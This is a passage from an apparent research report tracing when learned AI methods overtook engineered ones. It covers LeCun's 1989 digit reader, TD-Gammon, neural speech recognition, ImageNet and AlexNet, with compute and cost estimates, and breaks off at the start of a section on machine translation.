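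## 1989 to 1997: learned systems trained on ordinary workstations

In his 1998 paper Moravec also proposed that learning becomes the better method once the computer running the finished program is fast enough. He wrote that at 1 MIPS the best results come from finely hand-crafted programs that use every instruction efficiently, but that at 100 MIPS a program can weigh its input against many hypotheses. Doing so takes many parameters, which a learning procedure sets better than an overburdened programmer can. AI programs had typically run at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, so on this account researchers had little reason to prefer learning before the 1990s.

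His first example is software that reads printed text. Good programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. These programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and did very little learning. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples.

His other main example is speech recognition. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University led by Raj Reddy demonstrated Sphinx II, which transcribed continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. A learning procedure set its word detectors using hundreds of hours of recorded speech that thousands of volunteers supplied in exchange for pizza and ice cream.

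The threshold leaves out the computing needed for training, and Moravec never compared a learned program with a hand-crafted one on the same computer. His examples show that learning spread as machines got faster. They don't show whether it could have won earlier, though a digit reader from 1989 suggests that it could have.

### The 1989 digit reader

Yann LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988 and worked on reading handwritten zip codes. The US Postal Service provided 9,298 digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Its contractors had already scanned the envelopes, found the zip codes and cut them into single digits. LeCun's group trained on 7,291 of the digits and kept 2,007 for testing.

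*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) described the group's first network. The input was a digit shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and the output was ten numbers, one for each possible digit. LeCun built two facts about images into the layout. Each unit in the early layers took its input from a small patch of the image, because strokes are local. Units that covered different patches shared the same parameters, because a detector useful in one place is likely to be useful in another. That left 9,760 parameters, all learned in training. The 23 passes through the training images took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The finished network misread 5% of the test digits.

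A year earlier, Denker and colleagues' *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* had described a system that combined classical techniques with a neural network whose first layers had hand-chosen parameters. LeCun's network still depended on human knowledge for its layout, but it counts as a learned method under the definition used here.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, cut the design down to 2,578 parameters and added 2,549 printed digits to the training set. Training again took about three days, now on a SPARCstation 1. The new network got 3.4% of a mixed test set wrong. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%. A post office can pass doubtful digits to a person, so the group also measured how many it would have to set aside to bring the error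 rate down to 1%. It would have to set aside 9% of the handwritten digits, but this figure is optimistic because the group chose its cut-offs on the test set.

The group itself judged its results to be state of the art, without a shared contest like those that later settled such questions.

The finished reader ran on a personal computer with one signal-processing chip. Each second, the chip classified more than 30 prepared digits, which took about 3 million multiply-and-add steps. The network already had more parameters than anyone could sensibly set by hand, yet it needed much less than 100 MIPS, so Moravec's threshold was too high for images this small.

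Bell Labs also built special chips for networks of this kind. One, ANNA, ran a digit reader about 500 times faster than the best workstations, as LeCun (2019) recalled in *Deep Learning Hardware*. ANNA came close to commercial use, but AT&T chose software on standard signal processors. Within two years, reprogrammable chips had caught up with ANNA. By the late 1990s the group's software was reading between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States.

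### Running the 1989 experiment again in 2022

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the first network to find out what had limited its performance. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than on the Sun. He then added later methods one at a time, keeping each one.

| Training method | Passes through the data | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
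| As in 1989 | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy, an error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and simpler units | 80 | 32 |

The first change made the network fit its training images perfectly but didn't help on new ones. Most of the gain came from the last two steps, which stop a network from memorising a small dataset. Together the changes cut the errors by about 60%. The finished reader would have been no slower, but training would have taken almost 12 days on the Sun instead of three. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and it did worse than the 1989 layout.

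He also tested the effect of more training data. With 50,000 training images, about seven times as many, the 1989 method's error rate on the test digits fell from 4.09% to 2.74%. Adding the modern methods lowered it to 1.25%, or 24 misread digits.

The run with the extra data and the old method made 100 passes through 50,000 images, so the network processed 5 million examples, 30 times as many as in the original run. On the Sun, that would have taken about three months. The better methods needed much less computing time, and LeCun's group could have run them on the machine it already had. This suggests that the tightest limit in 1989 was knowledge of better methods.

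But slow computers also made it hard to find out what worked. The five runs in the table add up to 209 passes, which would have taken about 27 days on the Sun and took roughly a quarter of an hour on the laptop. Karpathy also knew in advance which changes were likely to help. Someone searching for them in 1989 would have had to spend computer time on the failures as well. Moravec had the same problem with his vision programs in the 1970s. Karpathy concluded that the next large gain would have needed a bigger network, and so a bigger computer.

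The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy's re-run used digits from MNIST, a later collection, shrunk to the old size. He also had to guess some details of the network and used a simpler training rule. The substitute digits may be easier, since the 1989 method made 82 errors on them and 102 on the originals. The originals also had flaws that no training method could fix. Le Cun and colleagues found that about half of their second network's errors came from digits that had been badly cut apart, and another quarter from wrong labels. The 60% cut in errors on MNIST would probably have been smaller on the real zip codes.

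### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the neural network in his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, by having it play against itself, so training did not depend on a supply of existing game data. The network takes in a board position and estimates how the game will end. After each roll of the dice, the program scores every legal move and plays the one with the best estimate, for both sides.

It learns by a rule called temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988. The rule moves each estimate towards the estimate made one move later, since the later one is closer to the end of the game:

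**weight change = α × (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × the sum over k, from 1 to t, of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y[k]**

Y[t] is the estimate at move t, and α scales the change to the network's weights. The gradient ∇Y[k] gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much each correction affects the estimates for earlier positions. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y[t+1].

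Tesauro expected little from training a backgammon network by self-play, because a network with random weights plays so badly that its games can last thousands of moves. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he first gave his networks only the positions of the pieces. The best of them played 200,000 games against itself in two weeks on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, then won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial ones. A network trained on more than 15,000 positions from expert play won 59.4% against the same program. The self-taught network matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

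To get past Neurogammon, he added the features he had designed by hand for that program, such as measures of blockade strength, and enlarged the network to more than 25,000 weights. The new system played over 300,000 games in more than a month of computing, then won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. He estimated that a human expert would win about 75% against Gammontool. The system counts as learned because self-play set every weight, but without the hand-designed features it had only tied Neurogammon.

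Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported three rounds of games between the program and top players. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, and version 2.0 lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Tech Monitor reported a 19–19 draw at the 1992 event, which is compatible with a 7-point loss because players can double the stakes and some wins count for more. Version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how experts open. For thirty years they had answered certain rolls by exposing a piece to build a strong point quickly, but most stopped after the program's analysis favoured another move. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reported that the program surpassed the best human players once a shallow search was added, and that other programmers had repeated the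 result.

The strongest engineered backgammon program was probably BKG, which Hans Berliner wrote in the 1970s. Robertie estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a game to the best players, and that TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25. On that estimate, the learned program overtook the engineered one in 1991, though the two never played each other.

The program succeeded partly because the game was backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a program that looks ahead faces several hundred possibilities at every turn, against 30 to 40 in chess. That made deep search, the engineered method that was winning at chess, impractical. Tesauro thought the dice also helped learning, because they push the program into varied positions and make small changes on the board produce small changes in the odds. He doubted that the method would work as well for chess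 or Go. Compute prices can't show how strong the engineered competition is in a given game, or how well the game suits learning.

### Speech on a machine 500 times faster

LeCun says researchers lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s because computers were slow, software had to be written from scratch, and only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition, had large datasets. Because networks had already done well on handwriting, speech is the best test of whether they lacked only computing power. One speech group had far more of it than its rivals.

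The standard speech recogniser was a hidden Markov model, which treats a word as a chain of hidden states, roughly the pieces of each sound. It uses the probability that one state follows another and the probability that each state produces the recorded audio. Most systems calculated the second kind with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves fitted to recordings. In 1989 Bourlard and Morgan, in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, proposed estimating those probabilities with a neural network. The network used a short window of sound on either side of each moment, and the rest of the hidden Markov model stayed the same.

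Nelson Morgan's group at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley then built a computer, the Ring Array Processor, to train such networks. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues described it in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*. Each board held four signal-processing chips with a combined peak speed of 128 million FLOP/s, and the chips passed data around a ring, so no chip needed a full copy of the network's weights. Ten boards reached about a billion FLOP/s, about 500 times the 2 million of a SPARCstation 2. At that ratio, a century of workstation computing takes about ten weeks. The group wanted to "test ideas at about the same rate that we come up with them", and it completed training studies that would have taken a workstation more than a century.

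*Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*, by Cohen, Franco and colleagues, added neural networks to a leading hidden Markov system and got better accuracy from simpler models. But most of the field kept its Gaussian mixtures. In 1998, Ellis's *Speech Recognition technology from the ICSI Realization Group* still presented the Berkeley hybrid as a "low-complexity alternative" to the mixtures. That changed around 2009, when groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM cut error rates significantly by replacing the mixtures with deep networks.

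If workstation speeds double every year, a 500-fold speedup equals nine years of progress. The Berkeley group had roughly the computing power in 1991 that an ordinary laboratory would have in 2000, and neural networks took about another nine years after that to win. So 500 times more computing was not enough. The experiment doesn't rule out that a much larger increase would have been enough. The graphics cards that LeCun credits for the later revival ran at around a trillion FLOP/s, a thousand times the speed of the Berkeley machine. He also credits better training methods, larger datasets and free software, but these arrived at about the same time as the faster chips, so the speech record doesn't show how much each contributed.

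### The dates

Handwriting and backgammon can be dated with the cost formula. The first digit reader did about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per image, at two FLOP each, and processed 167,693 examples. With the factor of three for training, that makes:

**64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP**

Over three days, this is only 250,000 FLOP/s. The second network had more connections and more training examples and needed 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP, or about 670,000 FLOP/s.

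At each move, TD-Gammon scored about 20 options, using 50,000 FLOP for each, and then adjusted its weights. If it trained on 300,000 games of 55 moves, the total was about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, 300 times the total for the first digit reader. Finishing in a month would have required about 7 million FLOP/s, or several times less if the program skipped inputs that were zero.

Moravec's prices imply that $10,000 bought about 1 MIPS in the mid-1980s and 10 MIPS in 1990, doubling each year after that. If each useful FLOP took ten instructions, which is a rough guess, the digit readers needed 2.5 to 7 MIPS and TD-Gammon needed up to 70. The company budget bought the same computing power ten doublings earlier, with each doubling taking 18 months in the 1980s and two years before that.

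| | Handwritten digits | Backgammon |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability date, $10,000 | 1987 to 1989 | 1991 to 1993 |
| Affordability date, $10 million | about 1970 | late 1970s |
| Data date | 1988 | none needed |
| Crossover | 1989 | 1991 |
| Lag, laboratory budget | a year or less | none |
| Lag, company budget | about 1 year | 12 to 16 years |

Measured against a laboratory's budget, both lags are about as short as they could be, partly because researchers choose problems that fit their machines. LeCun and Tesauro each worked on a task whose network would train in days or weeks. A researcher whose task needed ten years of training on a workstation would not have had a paper to publish in 1991. LeCun argues more generally that hardware limits which ideas researchers allow themselves to pursue.

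The company lags are less certain. The handwriting lag is one year only because the Buffalo digits date from about 1988. At five seconds each, one person could label all 9,298 digits in 13 hours, so the main cost was scanning the mail and cutting out the digits. A company could probably have made such a collection in 1975, which would make the lag 14 years. In backgammon, most of the 12 to 16 years passed before Sutton published the learning rule, so a rich buyer in 1980 would have had the hardware but no published method to run on it.

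Speech has no comparable row. Neural networks had to beat a method that was already learned, since both the Gaussian mixtures and the word detectors in Sphinx II were fitted to recordings. The Berkeley system was a hybrid, with a network inside a hidden Markov model whose structure people had designed. The 2009 result was therefore one learned method replacing another, which is not a crossover as defined here. The earlier shift from hand-written rules to statistics would be one, but it was gradual. Moravec places Sphinx II near the end of that shift, on a machine with about 115 MIPS, and gives no date for when a learned recogniser first beat the best engineered one.

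## 2005 to 2012: graphics cards, ImageNet and AlexNet

The Bell Labs digit readers worked on small, tidy images. LeCun and others got poor results when they tried neural networks on larger, more complicated pictures, and by 2008 many researchers had moved to other methods, as Understanding AI recounts. Programs that recognised objects in photographs were mostly engineered, passing hand-designed measurements to a support vector machine, a simple learned classifier that finds a boundary between groups of examples.

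In 2012 the convolutional network AlexNet beat the best of these programs by eleven percentage points in a public contest. It needed cheap chips that could do about 10^12 FLOP/s and more than a million labelled photographs. The chips and the photographs came from different people, neither of whom had neural networks in mind, so each has a separate history and date.

### Neural networks on graphics cards

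A graphics card computes the colour of every pixel on a screen many times a second. One pixel's colour rarely depends on another's, so the chip has hundreds of small processors that work in parallel. Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, which also splits into independent pieces. An ordinary processor (a CPU) is built for long sequences of varied instructions. Hooker points out that all of a CPU's data has to pass through a single channel to memory, which matrix multiplication quickly fills.

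At first, anyone who wanted to use a graphics card for other work had to store their numbers as images and write the calculation as instructions for colouring pixels. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a small network this way about three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard sped up convolutional networks that read documents by three to four times. Moore's law would have brought a gain of that size in three or four years, and getting it from graphics cards took a lot of awkward programming.

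Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, announced a remedy called CUDA in late 2006 and released the first full version in 2007. The software let people write short, ordinary programs that ran on hundreds of the chip's processors at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind, but AI researchers could also use it for the price of a gaming card. Investors thought the company was spending billions on a small academic market, and its share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

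The gains from CUDA were much larger. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported training up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU, and cut the time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. The cards of the time were perhaps twenty times as fast as such a CPU at peak, so part of the 70 probably came from comparing well-tuned GPU code with less well-tuned CPU code. Even so, the network was larger than AlexNet, which came three years later. It learned from unlabelled data, so nobody had to label the data first.

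Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had promoted neural networks for decades, used CUDA in 2009 for the speech recognition work that helped displace Gaussian mixtures. He told a conference of about a thousand researchers that they should buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

By 2010 and 2011, networks trained on graphics cards were setting records where labelled data already existed. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland trained large, plain networks on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and reached an error rate of 0.35%. In 2011 they won a contest for recognising German traffic signs, with about 50,000 images in 43 categories, and later beat the human score on the same test. These results are good evidence that chips and training methods were nearly ready before AlexNet. Photographs of ordinary scenes are harder to classify than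 digits or road signs because the object can appear at any size or angle, and nobody had tried these networks on a million such photographs.

### Labelling ImageNet

Before Fei-Fei Li started as a professor at Princeton in January 2007, she had built Caltech 101, a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories. She picked the images out of web searches herself over a few months. Other researchers began to use the dataset as a common test, and Li noticed that programs did better when they had more images and more varied ones.

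She then came across an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and decided to collect pictures of nearly all of them. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words. After she dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", about 22,000 categories of countable things remained.

Li planned to find candidate images with Google's image search and hire dozens of undergraduates to check them. She and her student Jia Deng sped up the checking as much as they could, for example by downloading the images in advance, but calculated that it would still take more than 18 years. Then she heard of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where she could hire as many people as she needed. This cut the time to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images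 that ended up in ImageNet, which makes at least 42 million judgements, not counting those on rejected candidates. Li's laboratory was close to running out of money throughout those two years, and one mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far".

ImageNet received little notice when it came out in 2009. The conference that accepted Li's paper gave it a poster session instead of a talk. To attract interest, she turned part of the dataset into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The main score was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

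Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010. The winner averaged the predictions of six models, each using different image measurements, and had an error rate of 28.2%. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner barely improved on that rate. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the programs of the day.

### How AlexNet worked

The 2012 entry came from Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how they shrank and cropped every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, subtracted the average image, and gave the network the raw colours. The network had eight layers of learned parameters. Five convolutional layers slid small filters across the image, and three more layers combined the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network had 60 million parameters,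 a thousand times as many as a digit-and-document reader that LeCun described in 1998. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, with 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

Some of the techniques saved compute. The units in older networks passed their input through a curve that flattens out for large values, and where the curve is flat, the network gets almost no signal about which way to adjust. AlexNet used rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, x) and so don't flatten out for positive inputs. In a test on a small network, ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as the older units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it with the older units would have taken about a month instead of five and a half days. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large without the change.

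The network was also too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on a GTX 580, so they put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

Other techniques reduced the amount of data needed. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million parameters. To stop the network from memorising its training images, the group trained on random 224-by-224 crops of each photograph and on their mirror images. This produced 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 very similar versions of each photograph. Without these extra versions, the group would have had to use a much smaller network. The CPU produced the crops while the graphics cards trained on the previous batch, so the cropping didn't slow training.

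Dropout was the other main defence against overfitting. It switched off each unit in two of the last three layers with a 50% chance, so no unit could rely on particular others. This roughly doubled the number of training passes needed. Extra compute could therefore partly substitute for scarce data, and a group with more labelled images might have needed fewer passes. Shifted images and dropout also accounted for most of the gain when Karpathy modernised the 1989 digit reader.

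| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up: several classifiers using hand-designed image measurements | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| One AlexNet trained first on 15 million images | 16.6% |
| Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them trained first on 15 million images | 15.3% |

AlexNet's 15.3% error rate came from combining seven networks, and the two that were first trained on all of ImageNet must have cost far more than the other five. But a single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, so the relevant cost for the crossover is that of training one network.

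### What the run cost

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the training compute in two ways. One is to count operations. AlexNet does about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, at two FLOP each, and training triples that:

**0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 passes ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP**

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17, and the difference is probably rounding. The other way starts from the hardware. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is also the average that Epoch AI lists for the hardware in machine-learning papers of 2012. Five and a half days are 475,000 seconds, so the two cards could have done at most:

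**2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,000 = 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP**

OpenAI assumes that the run achieved a third of this, or 5 × 10^17. That is close to the counted figure, which implies that the cards ran at 31% of their peak.

The two GTX 580 cards cost about $500 each, or about $1,000 in total, a tenth of the laboratory budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) spreads the price of a chip over two years of use, and by that method the hardware cost of the run was about $8.

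Older hardware would have had to sustain about 10^12 FLOP/s to finish in the same time. In 2002, a $1,000 desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 could do four 32-bit operations per cycle, or about 10^10 FLOP/s at peak. OpenAI assumes that CPUs achieve 17% of peak on this kind of work. On that assumption, the run would have needed about 600 desktops, costing about $600,000.

In 1997 only one computer in the world, ASCI Red, was fast enough to train AlexNet in about five days, the time two gaming cards took fifteen years later. Intel built it for Sandia National Laboratories to simulate nuclear weapons, and it cost about $50 million. It was the first computer to pass 10^12 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer test, and the five-day estimate assumes its speed on that test. At 17% of its peak speed, it would have needed eighteen days, and matching the gaming cards would have taken three such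 machines, costing about $150 million. Moravec's figures for personal computers in 1997, at ten instructions per FLOP, give a cost of $100 million, in the middle of that range.

| Year | Hardware for the same run in 5.5 days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | One to three ASCI Reds | $50 million to $160 million |
| 2002 | 600 desktop computers | $600,000 |
| 2007 | Nine GeForce 8800 GTX cards | $5,400 |
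| 2012 | Two GTX 580 cards | $1,000 |

The cost fell below $10 million between 1997 and 2002, probably around 1999. The date when a laboratory could afford the hardware is less clear. Nine of the cards that Nvidia sold when CUDA came out matched the peak speed of two GTX 580s. They cost $5,400, or about $11,000 with computers and a network, so a laboratory could just about have bought the hardware in 2007. But splitting one network over nine cards was much harder than splitting it over two, and OpenAI notes that software for training on many cards was uncommon even from 2012 to 2014. A laboratory that wanted to use only two cards had to wait for the GTX 580, which went on sale in late 2010.

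The 2002 and 1997 figures are optimistic for the same reason, since nobody then had software to spread a network like this over hundreds of desktops. Extending Epoch AI's smooth trend for graphics cards backwards from 2012 is even more misleading. It puts the $10,000 date in 2004, when researchers still had to write their calculations as graphics operations.

### A run that fits the hardware by design

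Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the cards' memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of the network, and that faster cards and bigger datasets would improve their results. AlexNet therefore took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train because two gaming cards could do about that much in five days. If Nvidia's cards had been twice as fast, the group would presumably have trained a bigger network and still spent $1,000 on hardware.

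This makes the affordability date partly circular. Suppose a group runs $1,000 of new hardware at full capacity for a week. Whatever the task, and even if the run fails, a $10,000 budget could have paid for the same run 3.3 price-halvings earlier, which is three to eight years at the rates in this period. A date calculated this way depends on how much the winners spent and how quickly prices were falling, and it is a poor measure of how much compute the task needed.

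To find out how little compute a learned method needed to win, somebody has to fix the level of performance and look for the smallest run that reaches it. Krizhevsky and colleagues made one such comparison by training a smaller network, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, on a single card. Its top-5 error was 1.2 points higher than that of the two-card version. On the 2010 contest data, the two-card network had a top-5 error of 17.0% and the best published engineered method 25.7%, so the smaller network would still have won by about seven points, using $500 of hardware.

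Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained AlexNet with modern code and got a top-5 error of 20.9%, a little worse than the original but still better than the 2012 runner-up. They then trained a series of later networks on the same images and measured how much compute each one needed to reach that error rate.

| Network | Passes through the data | Compute saved, relative to AlexNet |
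|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 44× |

A doubling in hardware every two years would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. Most of EfficientNet's reduction in compute came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains mainly to a few ideas, such as rescaling the signals between layers, adding shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, leaving out connections that contribute little, and matching a network's size to the task. EfficientNet's layout came partly from an automated search, and the 44-fold reduction doesn't include the compute used for that search.

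The factor of 44 depends on some details of training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Changing the schedule for shrinking the later networks' adjustments made a difference of two to four times. Newer networks weren't always more efficient. For example, VGG-11 needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Epoch AI objects that the method is sensitive to the accuracy target. An easy target makes algorithms look less important, because older networks can reach it with a bit more compute, and a hard one makes them seem to account for nearly all the progress. The choice of target can change the measured pace by about a factor of ten. The range around Epoch AI's own nine-month estimate is 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found.

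Even a 30-fold reduction in compute moves the laboratory date from 2007 to about 2003, and the company date to the mid-1990s. With the 2019 recipe, the run takes about 10^16 FLOP, or three hours on the two GTX 580s. In 2002, it would have needed 14 desktop computers costing $14,000 in total, and in 1997 it would have needed $1 million to $4 million of hardware.

A group that didn't know about ReLUs might have needed six times AlexNet's compute, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the progress that first makes a result possible is usually larger than the later savings, perhaps a hundredfold or more. This is hard to measure because nobody scales up the old method just to see how much compute it would have needed.

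So the compute needed for the same result ranged from 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, depending on what the researchers knew. That is a factor of about 260, or eight halvings of price, which would take sixteen years at two years each. A forecaster in 2002 who knew future chip prices perfectly would still have had to guess where in that range the winning method would fall.

### The kind of chip

In 2012 a team at Google used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores to train a network on millions of unlabeled still images from YouTube. One of the network's units learned to respond to cats. In *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* (2013), Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards. Hooker compares the 16,000 cores with two cores and four graphics cards, which is closer to the hardware in one of the three machines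 than in all three.

If Google's machines cost $2,000 each, the experiment used $2 million of hardware. Coates and colleagues' twelve cards would have cost about $6,000, and the three complete machines perhaps $15,000. These prices are rough, but Google's hardware cost over a hundred times as much, a gap that would take about fourteen years to close if prices halved every two years. The two experiments took place within about a year of each other. Someone forecasting from the price of ordinary processors would have concluded that universities couldn't afford the experiment until the mid-2020s.

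This is the central point of Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery". The title refers to ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Cheap general-purpose chips suited neural networks badly, and companies had little reason to build anything else. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. For decades, the next general-purpose processor would overtake a specialised one, as happened to the Bell Labs chip ANNA. Graphics cards avoided this problem because people bought them to play video games. Hooker calls their second use, training neural networks, a fluke.

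The Berkeley speech group's Ring Array Processor complicates this account. Hooker lists it among the machines whose designs favoured logic programming and suited neural networks poorly, but Morgan's group built it to train neural networks, so the right kind of chip existed by 1991. At its peak of 10^9 FLOP/s, the machine would have taken fifteen years to train AlexNet. The kind of chip helped, but a laboratory also needed about a thousand times more computing power for the same money.

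The hardware lottery can make forecasts wrong in either direction. A method can become affordable very quickly if it suits the next cheap chip, but may look like a failure for years if it doesn't. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on graphics cards, so researchers can't easily find out whether they would win at scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, where hardware built for one dominant design may discourage work on others. A list of crossovers can't include methods that lost for this reason.

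### The dates

ImageNet came out in 2009, by which time both budgets could have paid for the compute, but AlexNet didn't win until three years later. Part of the delay was probably due to researchers' doubts about neural networks. In a prologue to a reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recalled that most vision researchers thought a vision system had to be designed by hand. They wrote that around the time of their win, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

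Habit also limited how much compute researchers used. On the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, a milestone system at the end of 2009 used about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which one 2007 graphics card could have done in about half an hour. Researchers were using a tiny fraction of the compute a laboratory could already afford, and OpenAI notes that training on graphics cards was uncommon before 2012. Growth in compute sped up at some point between 2010 and 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump and couldn't date the change more precisely.

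Some of AlexNet's methods were also recent. Hinton and a colleague published their work on ReLUs in 2010, and his group described dropout only in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that their network overfitted substantially without dropout. It is unknown whether a smaller network without dropout could have won in 2010, but it could have scored about ten points worse than AlexNet and still won.

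| | Image recognition |
|---|---|
| Affordability date, $10,000 | 2007 to 2010 |
| Affordability date, $10 million | about 1999 |
| Data date | 2009 |
| Crossover | 2012 |
| Lag, laboratory budget | 2 to 3 years |
| Lag, company budget | 3 years |

Both lags are short, but the company lag is short only because of the data date. That date depended on whether people wanted such a dataset as well as on whether they could pay for it. The contest's 1.2 million training images were about a twelfth of ImageNet, so labelling them would have taken about a year and a half at the pace Li and Deng calculated for their Princeton students. At Li's own pace on Caltech 101, if "a few months" means three, the work would have taken one person about 33 years. At $30,000 a year, that would have cost about $1 million, a tenth of the company budget.

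Google has offered image search since 2001, so a company that wanted such a dataset could probably have had one by 2003 or 2004, even without Mechanical Turk. Counted from then, the company lag would be eight or nine years. Li says nobody had built one because, before ImageNet, "people did not believe in data".

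## 2013 to 2017: the training budgets of neural machine translation

Translation researchers relied on large datasets well before vision researchers did. The earliest translation systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. According to *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022), such systems need little computing power to run, but programs that learned from translated text eventually produced better translations, given enough text on the right subject. *Natural Language Processing Advancements By Deep Learning* (2020) dates the first successful statistical systems to the 1990s, when more bilingual text became available.

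Google's statistical system ranked first in translating both Arabic and Chinese into English in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. By late 2007 Google had dropped the rule-based software behind most of its public translation service. That was translation's crossover to learned methods, by the definition used here. When neural networks beat the statistical systems in 2014, one learned method replaced another, as in speech recognition in 2009. This report still includes a set of dates for that change because translation researchers published their hardware and training times, and because the statistical method left so much for people to design.

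### Phrase-based translation

The statistical method that Google and most researchers used learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with human translations. One program works out which words in each pair correspond. Another collects short sequences of words that match up and records how often each translates as what, which produces a phrase table with many millions of entries. A third counts word sequences in ordinary text in the target language, to estimate how natural a sentence sounds. To translate, the system cuts the input into phrases, tries many translations and orderings, and keeps the candidate with the highest score:

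**score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₙhₙ**

Each h is a feature, such as the probability of the chosen phrases, the naturalness of the output or a penalty for moving words too far. A tuning program uses sentences held back from training to set the weights λ. The phrases are learned, but people choose the features and design the chain of programs.

The tuning program usually maximises BLEU, the field's standard score. BLEU counts how many of the one-word to four-word sequences in the output also occur in a human translation, and penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only between systems that use the same test sentences and the same rules for splitting text into words.

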